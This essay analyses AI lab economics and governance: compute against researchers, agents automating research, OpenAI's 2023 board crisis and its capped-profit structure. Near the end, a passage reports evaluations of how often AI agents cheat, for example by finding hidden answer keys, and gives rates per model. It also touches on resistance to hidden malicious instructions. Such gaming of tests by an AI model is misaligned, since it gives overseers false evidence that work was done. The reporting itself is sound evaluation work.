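Ilya Sutskever has been on both sides of this dispute. In early 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, but by mid-2017 he was asking for thousands of GPUs. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no product. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

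Sutskever says researchers tinkered from 2012 to 2020, then spent five years scaling, or putting more data and compute into a recipe they already trusted. Companies liked scaling because they could use scaling laws to predict roughly what their money would buy, whereas research might yield nothing. But the supply of training text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He says models still generalise far worse than people and need far more examples to learn from. He thinks the field is missing some principle of learning, and that everyone's rush to do the same thing left it with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

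Sutskever's argument depends on the claim that good ideas can be tested with little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, used two GPUs. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. He accepts that building the best system takes much more compute than showing that an idea works.

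Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A lab with 50 ideas and little compute can't tell which of them is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but said that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas, because rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. His answer is not very convincing, and testing ideas may cost much more than coming up with them. SSI had raised $3 billion in its lifetime, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 alone, most of it on exploration.

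Other critics of scaling disagree about what is missing. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had set AGI back perhaps five to ten years. He blamed the secrecy it had started and the rush into language models, which left little room for other approaches. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, has called language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

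Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, complains that language models imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. Yet his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite of people who believe in scaling, because it argues that methods which exploit growing compute eventually beat methods built on human cleverness. So Sutton objects to how labs use their compute, but not to their having a lot of it.

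Chollet and Sutton also complain that money goes to scaling and leaves too little for basic research. Yet investors have given large sums to well-known researchers with unfinished ideas. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 new research labs that had raised a combined $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. LeCun's company has raised about $1 billion. The Economist puts SSI's total at $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at $7 billion.

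The complaint is fairer if it is about how the money is divided. All 29 labs together raised less than half of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026. Fame also helped many of the founders, an advantage that an unknown researcher with a strange idea doesn't have. Keen Technologies, the start-up that Sutton joined in 2023, raised only $20 million in 2022. Nobody has good figures on whether fundamental research outside language models has gained or lost funding since the boom began.

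In July 2026 SSI took a large investment from Nvidia and said the money would let it multiply its compute tenfold within a year, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote. It has an obvious reason to tell investors this. But if the statement is true, SSI was short of ideas until it found one worth scaling, and then it was short of compute. In that case, money becomes more useful to a lab once it has good ideas.

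Scaled systems also achieved more in 2026 than their critics had led people to expect. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Both systems came from labs that had spent tens of billions of dollars on compute. These results show that such models can do more than repeat what people have already thought of.

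These proofs don't refute all of Sutskever's argument. A model can practise mathematics with perfectly reliable feedback because a computer can check formal proofs, but most work offers no such feedback. In 2025 Sutskever had already granted that models were better than the average person at mathematics and coding. His complaint was that they are much worse at *learning*, and we can't tell from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis how many examples its author needed. It is also hard to separate the contributions of money and ideas to these successes, because the labs with the most compute also employ many of the people with the best ideas.

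### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

Economists would treat this as a question about the research production function, the formula that gives a lab's research output from its compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate one for frontier labs. In their model, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on how good they already are and on research effort F, where

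F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for research, L is labour, and γ sets how much weight compute gets. The number in dispute is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above one, enough extra thinking can make up for missing compute, for instance by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below one, a fixed stock of compute caps research however many researchers a lab has.

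Suppose a lab starts with one unit each of compute and labour, weighted equally, and then gets ten times as much labour but no more compute. Its research effort rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if the elasticity is zero.

Nobody can observe F directly, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what labs bought. A lab that wants to keep its costs down will shift towards compute when researchers become more expensive relative to chips. The more it shifts for a given change in relative prices, the more easily one can replace the other. The equation is ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant, where K is compute, L is research labor, σ is the elasticity of substitution, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one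 lab in one year. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

They then counted experiments instead of raw compute, measuring research compute as a multiple of the compute in the lab's training runs. Small-scale results don't always carry over, so researchers need to test improvements at close to full size, and full size keeps growing. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

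The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they were replacing labor with a cheaper substitute. But training runs grew faster than prices fell. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Measured by the price of experiments, labs were spending a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising faster than wages, as buyers do when they can't do without it.

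Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This most weakens the estimate that counts experiments, because it gives every lab the same number of full-size experiments every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, so the estimate reflects changes in headcount. The ratio may also be far off. By Epoch AI's later estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on its final training runs. An error in the ratio would distort the results only if the true ratio changed over the years.

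The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay. The raw-compute version has better data, but if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the elasticity, and it changed it completely. So we can't tell from the study whether a lab short of chips can make up for the shortage with better ideas, as DeepSeek partly did with V3.

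*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good at predicting text as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates of the gain from better algorithms across the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so on these figures ideas have contributed about as much as hardware.

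But many of those ideas pay off only with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress was worth about 1.5-fold a year on small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If labs stopped adding compute, some of the ideas would lose their value. (It's also possible that researchers found ideas suited to big models because their employers were building big models, and would find other kinds if they had to.)

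### What researchers' pay shows

OpenAI's 2016 offers of about $300,000 were small compared with recent ones. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, had received an offer that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed the description. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* concluded that compute had become more abundant and that talent was "the new bottleneck". The chip shortage of early 2026 soon made the claim about compute out of date.

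A high price is one sign of a binding constraint, and the high pay of top researchers shows that they are scarce. But their pay also depends on how much compute they direct. A researcher who could raise the productivity of OpenAI's $50 billion of compute for 2026 by 1% would be worth $500 million to the company that year. At a lab with a hundredth of that budget, the same improvement would be worth $5 million. Pay for the best researchers would therefore have risen sharply with compute budgets even if such people had become no rarer.

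Researchers as a group still cost less than compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 40% more on R&D compute than on staff and other non-compute costs combined. The famous pay packages went to very few people and are weak evidence about whether a lab would gain much from hiring another hundred ordinary engineers.

Much of this money also moves skilled people between labs without adding to the number in the field. High pay should draw in more students, but they need years of training, and longer to learn which ideas still work on a very large model.

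Liang's view that the talent gap is fundamentally a compute gap makes sense, because researchers learn what works at scale by running large experiments, and ambitious ones prefer employers who let them. A Stanford group with fewer than 70 GPUs can't give its students that experience. Still, compute can't be the whole explanation. SSI attracted excellent people with a small fraction of OpenAI's compute, and DeepSeek trained V3 with fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals had. Even with all the chips it wanted, DeepSeek would need time to give its staff the experience that OpenAI's staff already have.

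### When compute does the research

Labs increasingly use *agents* for research work. These are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing its errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may be because researchers changed which tasks they handed over.

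At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5 in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

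The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the software that serves models. People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on the initial stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

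These changes matter for the question of money because they let a lab produce labour from compute. Whitfill and Wu write the labour available to a lab as H + AK/c, where H is its human staff, K is the compute it uses to run AI researchers, A is the efficiency of its algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. A lab that can't hire more people can run more AI researchers instead.

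The imaginary lab from earlier could get only three units of compute and four of staff, which left $3 billion of its budget idle. Suppose that a unit of compute can now do the work of four units of staff. The lab's best plan is to give 0.6 of its compute to AI researchers and keep 2.4 for experiments, which raises its output from 3.37 to 3.55. The limits on it also change in importance:

| | Gain from one more unit of compute | Gain from one more unit of staff | Gain from another $1 billion alone |
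|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the research | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0 |
| AI can do some of it | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0 |

Compute becomes more valuable and people become less valuable. Money still adds nothing by itself, because this lab can't buy more chips. Once it can buy them, it can spend its idle $3 billion on both experiments and researchers, and a shortage of people no longer stops it from spending.

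This example assumes that labour can replace compute fairly well. If the elasticity is near zero, a lab gets little from a million AI researchers who have to queue for the same machines to run experiments. OpenAI similarly said in its September report on research acceleration that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If both losses are worth the same agents, then losing 30% of the compute hurts about as much as losing 40% of the people. The choice was hypothetical and the estimate is rough, but it measures the trade-off between compute and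 people more directly than data on wages and chip prices do.

If AI improves AI research enough, progress could speed up without any more money. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong that feedback would have to be, with compute and human staff held fixed. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grew about threefold a year, so a gain in efficiency can sustain itself only if it raises research effort in the same proportion. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. Each point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for those 6.5 points to multiply it by 2.7.

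They estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI, but in spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose about 16 points in between, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham's team think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true average was probably lower. But coding agents went from marginal to indispensable over this period, so the most recent points may have been worth more than the early ones.

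Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less sceptical. In this model, progress becomes self-sustaining only if AI both takes over more research tasks and does more with each unit of compute, because automating more tasks alone spreads the same machines more thinly. This happened in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and a shortage of it could stop the process.

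There is little sign yet of a dramatic change in pace. The iXBT article reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. But most of the surge in agents' work came after May 2026, so much of its effect may not have appeared yet. Thezvi's *AI #193* reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

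Real labs don't hold their compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues show that a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce acceleration when combined with the loop in which revenue pays for more compute. Money then pays for both experiments and the researchers who design them, as long as chipmakers can supply the hardware.

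## Whether control of a lab changes what it builds

Money can buy a lab chips and researchers, but somebody has to decide what they work on, and OpenAI's founders thought it mattered a great deal who did. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever objected to terms for a for-profit company because they feared the terms could leave Musk in sole control of AGI. Altman testified that in one "particularly hair-raising moment" the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children, as Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

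Who controls a lab affects the technology itself if the founders were right, but mostly affects who gets the profits if competition pushes every lab towards the same systems.

### Control on paper and in practice

When OpenAI took investors' money in 2019, it separated control of the company from the right to its profits. OpenAI said at the time that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and that those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

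An investor can get some control of a lab without a seat on its board. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three deals between 2019 and 2023. The deals gave Microsoft a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 employees inside the lab, and a say in "major decisions" that affected those sales. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered questions about the terms in court, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site.

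The first deal also let Microsoft block mergers, according to New Yorker reporting quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation, even at its investors' expense, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had put that promise at the top of his list of safety demands. He discovered the veto as the deal was closing. Altman says he doesn't remember their confrontation about it.

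These are all *formal* rights. *Effective* control is the ability to get a decision carried out. A board may have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to use it if the staff would leave too. An investor with no vote may get its way because the lab runs on the investor's computers.

For control to change what a lab builds, four conditions must hold:

1. The people in control want something that investors would not have chosen anyway.
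2. They know what the lab is doing.
3. They can act without the lab falling apart.
4. Their decisions change the systems that the lab builds or releases.

Even then, the field as a whole may build much the same things, because rivals can build whatever one lab turns down.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Five days later it voted to bring him back.

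Sutskever, a director and the lab's chief scientist, had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. The three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

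At least some of these directors wanted something that investors did not. After the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Few investors would say that about a company they had put billions into. Sutskever thought Toner would be right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these.

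The directors knew less than they needed to. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. McCauley said OpenAI's structure was designed to resist pressure from investors but relied on its leaders to keep the board informed. She said directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Mira Murati, the technology chief at the time, said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Altman rejected these descriptions and called himself honest and trustworthy, and the jury did not rule on who was right.

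The board's own inquiry was also thin. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. One complaint concerned the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

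The directors acted despite poor information, but they failed because they couldn't hold the lab together afterwards. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, but hundreds said they would leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Nadella wanted "to hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

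The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever then backed Altman's return as a "Hail Mary" to save the lab. Reuters reports in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) that Sutskever hadn't known at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff.

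Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman, but it could offer the staff somewhere else to do the same work. Nadella and his colleagues also discussed 14 possible directors for the next board and vetoed at least two, according to AI News (2026), which reposted a report from Wired. Although the nonprofit formally controlled the lab that week, the staff and Microsoft together had effective control.

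Better information might have helped the directors keep that control. Nadella said he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had done wrong. The board might have persuaded more of the staff to stay if it had documented its case and been ready to publish it, though by then many may have cared more about the lab's survival than about the board's reasons.

It is also unclear whether a successful dismissal would have changed OpenAI's models. Toner testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause". The directors objected to Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to oversight, not to a particular product. A new chief executive would have had the same staff, if they stayed, and needed the same computers from Microsoft.

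### From research to products

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it could do the most good by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI.

OpenAI launched its first commercial product in June 2020, a service that let other companies build on its language models. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, with a paid version a few months later. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the lab became less focused on research and more on products. But OpenAI continued to do research, and its R&D budget for 2025 was more than two and a half times what it spent on serving customers.

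The nonprofit formally controlled OpenAI throughout these years. Its directors may well have approved of selling products, which brought in money and showed the public what AI could do. But if they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, they did not decide to release OpenAI's most important product. Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, so the move towards products began with the terms on which the lab got its computers.

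OpenAI's Superalignment team is a more direct test of whether control affects research. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced that Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead a group working on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the group 20% of the compute the lab had "secured to date" and aimed to solve the problem within four years.

The team never got anything close to the promised 20%, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Executives reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

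The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, 20% of its current stock is only 5% of its stock a year later and just over 1% after two years.

Sutskever was on the board that controlled OpenAI when the lab made this promise, and he led the team that was supposed to benefit. Yet executives who reported to Altman decided how many chips the team got. The board formally controlled the lab but evidently not its compute budget, where many of the decisions about what to build are made.

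Five of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's safety researchers had more trouble getting compute after November 2023, when Sutskever left the board and stopped working at the lab. If these sources are right, a change in who had influence at OpenAI changed what its safety researchers could do. A sixth source said that compute had been short from the start, which would mean that Sutskever's seat on the board had never helped much.

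OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI would emphasize testing models in development over theoretical ways to make future ones safe. The shortage of chips stopped the team from trying its more ambitious ideas, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's later models would have behaved differently if the team had received its chips.

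### Founders who chose differently

Liang has refused to take DeepSeek into video generation or to pursue a mass-market app, though either might have made money. MiniMax, by contrast, builds video generators. Liang could refuse because he ran the lab himself, knew first-hand what was happening there, and had no outside investors to satisfy until 2026.

This is good evidence that a controller can change which products a lab makes, but it is not conclusive, because DeepSeek's shortage of chips gave Liang another reason to avoid video. OpenAI, which had far more compute and very different owners, also gave up its video generator when compute ran short.

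Safe Superintelligence is a stronger case. Sutskever raised billions of dollars for it without a product to sell, and said in his deposition that its purpose was "a new and different kind of research". An ordinary investor-run company would probably have released something sooner. But both labs followed their founders' wishes without needing an unusual legal structure. Their investors chose to back those founders, so they may have wanted long-term research themselves.

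### Why labs with different owners end up alike

Of the large labs, Anthropic was probably the most likely to have controllers who wanted something other than profit. Its founders left OpenAI after disputes about safety, and gave trustees without a financial stake a role in choosing directors. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards.

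The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The same four labs also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. They made these changes under different kinds of control. A foundation controls OpenAI, a listed company owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta.

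A lab that pauses alone gives up its lead and its influence while its rivals carry on, which is a reasonable argument for dropping a promise to do so. Someone who cared only about safety could accept that argument, and it fits Amodei's later call for a legally required wait that would bind every frontier lab. Dropping the promise also suited a company that would soon sell shares to the public. Whether the motive was safety or the share sale, competition led people with unusual aims to do what ordinary investors would have wanted.

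The leading labs also build similar products. They all train large language models in much the same way and sell them as chatbots and agents. They learn from the same published research and hire one another's staff. Customers move to whichever model is best, so a lab that ignored coding agents, for example, would lose the revenue it needs for its next model.

In his deposition, Sutskever suggested another reason for convergence. He expects that, with very few exceptions, the person in charge of AGI will be someone good at getting power, and he compared the choice to one between politicians. If he is right, labs with different legal structures may still end up with similar leaders.

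A lab that holds back may delay the field only slightly. If OpenAI had decided in August 2025 not to release GPT-5, customers would probably have had a model about as good that November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A longer delay would require several labs to hold back together.

### Comparing labs' conduct

Similar models can still come with different safeguards. Supporters of mission-led control therefore point to how labs release their models, what they spend on safety and how much they disclose. DeepSeek lets anyone download and modify its models, while Anthropic keeps control of Claude and can cut off a user. Anthropic also publishes instructions it gives Claude. Labs' spending on safety is harder to compare, but the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

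The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. They looked at 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 respectively, on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

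Two other groups have tested how often AI agents cheat, for instance by finding a hidden answer key instead of doing the task. The security start-up Gray Swan published its results in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

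| Lab | Safety index, July 2026 | Cheating in Gray Swan's tests | Cheating in CheatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) |
| Meta | Fourth place | – | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| xAI | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) |
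| DeepSeek | F | – | 75% |
| Mistral | F | – | – |

The index appears to support the view that control matters. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with special structures meant to protect a mission, took the top two places. In a random ranking of the nine labs, the chance of that would be 1 in 36.

Besides luck, another possible explanation is Amodei's concern for safety. He was demanding safety guarantees at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, and that concern could have produced both Anthropic's unusual structure and its good grade. If so, the same people might have done as well in an ordinary company. Nine labs are too few to separate the effect of a structure from the effect of the founders who chose it, especially as the labs also differ in wealth, age and nationality.

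The scores give little reason to credit the structures. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary listed company, by only 0.27. DeepSeek's F suggests that a controller who resists commercial pressure won't necessarily be careful about safety. The reviewers doubted that formal safeguards would work even at the better labs. They urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes.

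A lab's rank in the index can change while the same person controls it. Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg still controlled Meta, and Musk still controlled xAI, although it had become part of SpaceX.

The grades also partly measure how much a company tells the reviewers. Only five of the eight companies in the previous edition answered its survey, according to Fortune (2025). Laws also matter. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese labs' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety plans as American and European legal deadlines approached.

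Tests of models don't depend on what labs disclose, but they show large differences within a single company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both models have the same owner, so ownership can't explain the difference between them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, by contrast, are 3.3 percentage points apart. Gray Swan says models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check without doing the task. The details of training may therefore matter more than who controls the lab.

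The ranking also depends on the test. OpenAI's models had the four best results in Gray Swan's cheating test, but in CheatBench Anthropic's came first and Meta's second. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee, though Gray Swan says that it funds its public tests independently and controls the findings.

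Following one lab through a change of control would be more informative than comparing different labs, and OpenAI is the closest example. After Altman's return, Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than the people they replaced, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team within six months. But the change of control may not have caused this, because ChatGPT's success was transforming the company at the same time and the team's leaders had resigned. A better test would be a lab whose control changed for reasons unrelated to its aims or success, but no frontier lab has had such a change yet.

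## How a cap on investors' profits works

Control of a lab may mostly determine who gets its profits. OpenAI tried to settle who would get its profits in 2019, before it had any, by capping how much investors could ever receive.

### The terms of 2019

OpenAI's new company was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran it as general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners with claims on its profits. Each limited partner agreed in advance to a cap on their returns. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as the risks fell. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

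Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This warning appeared in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

Directors with a financial stake could not vote on conflicts of interest, which included every decision to pay out profits. Only directors without a stake could therefore decide when, if ever, investors got their money.

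### The arithmetic

In simplified form, an investor receives

payout = the smaller of s × D and m × I

where s is the investor's share of profits, D is the total profit that the company distributes, m is the cap and I is the investment. Real contracts are more complicated because some investors get paid before others. The University of Michigan, which invested $20 million before Microsoft put in anything, reportedly ranked ahead of Microsoft, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026).

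Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 10% of a lab's profits, with a cap of 20 times. The probabilities here are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Lab distributes | Payout without a cap | Payout with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success | 9% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Extreme success | 1% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Expected payout | | | $10.9 billion | $1.1 billion |

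The cap reduces the investor's expected payout by nine-tenths, or $9.8 billion. The entire reduction comes from the 1 case in 100 in which $980 billion goes to the nonprofit instead of the investor. In the other 99 cases, the investor gets what it would have received without the cap.

The investment is still profitable on average, but a gain of 10% over ten years is less than 1% a year, and a government bond would normally do better. A real investor would therefore ask for a bigger share or a higher cap. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the expected payout would be $1.9 billion, or about 6.6% a year over ten years.

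If an investor will get either the maximum return or nothing, it breaks even when its chance of getting the maximum is one divided by the cap multiple. A cap of 100 times its investment is enough for an investor who sees a 1% chance of success, while a cap of seven times requires a chance of about 14%. So a lab can offer lower caps as it becomes less likely to fail.

### What the cap does to incentives

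In the example, the cap takes effect once the lab has distributed $200 billion. Until then, the investor gets ten cents of every dollar distributed and has the same reason to want popular products and quick sales as it would without a cap. OpenAI was still making heavy losses in 2025, so its investors would have been far from the point where a cap reduced their interest in profit.

An investor's attitude to risk changes near the cap. Suppose an investor is due 10% of what the lab distributes, up to a cap of $20 billion. The lab is certain to distribute $200 billion, but could instead take a gamble with a 10% chance of distributing $10 trillion and a 90% chance of distributing nothing. Without the cap, the investor would expect $100 billion from the gamble instead of a certain $20 billion, and would favour it. With the cap, the investor would expect only $2 billion from the gamble, and would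 object.

A less successful lab gets no such protection. Suppose it could either distribute a certain $20 billion or gamble on a 20% chance of distributing $200 billion. Each investor would expect $4 billion from the gamble, compared with $2 billion from the certain payout, so both would want to gamble. If the gamble harmed other people, neither investor would lose more than its stake. A cap contains no safety requirement, and it discourages recklessness only in labs that are already enormously profitable.

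A fixed cap can even increase the pressure to move quickly. An investor who can never receive more than $20 billion would rather have it in 2030 than in 2040, whereas an investor without a cap might accept a delay in return for a bigger payout.

The cap also doesn't give anyone control of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit had separate rights to receive the profits above the cap and to choose the company's directors. In 2025 it gave up its right to those profits but still chooses the directors.

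### Too high or too low

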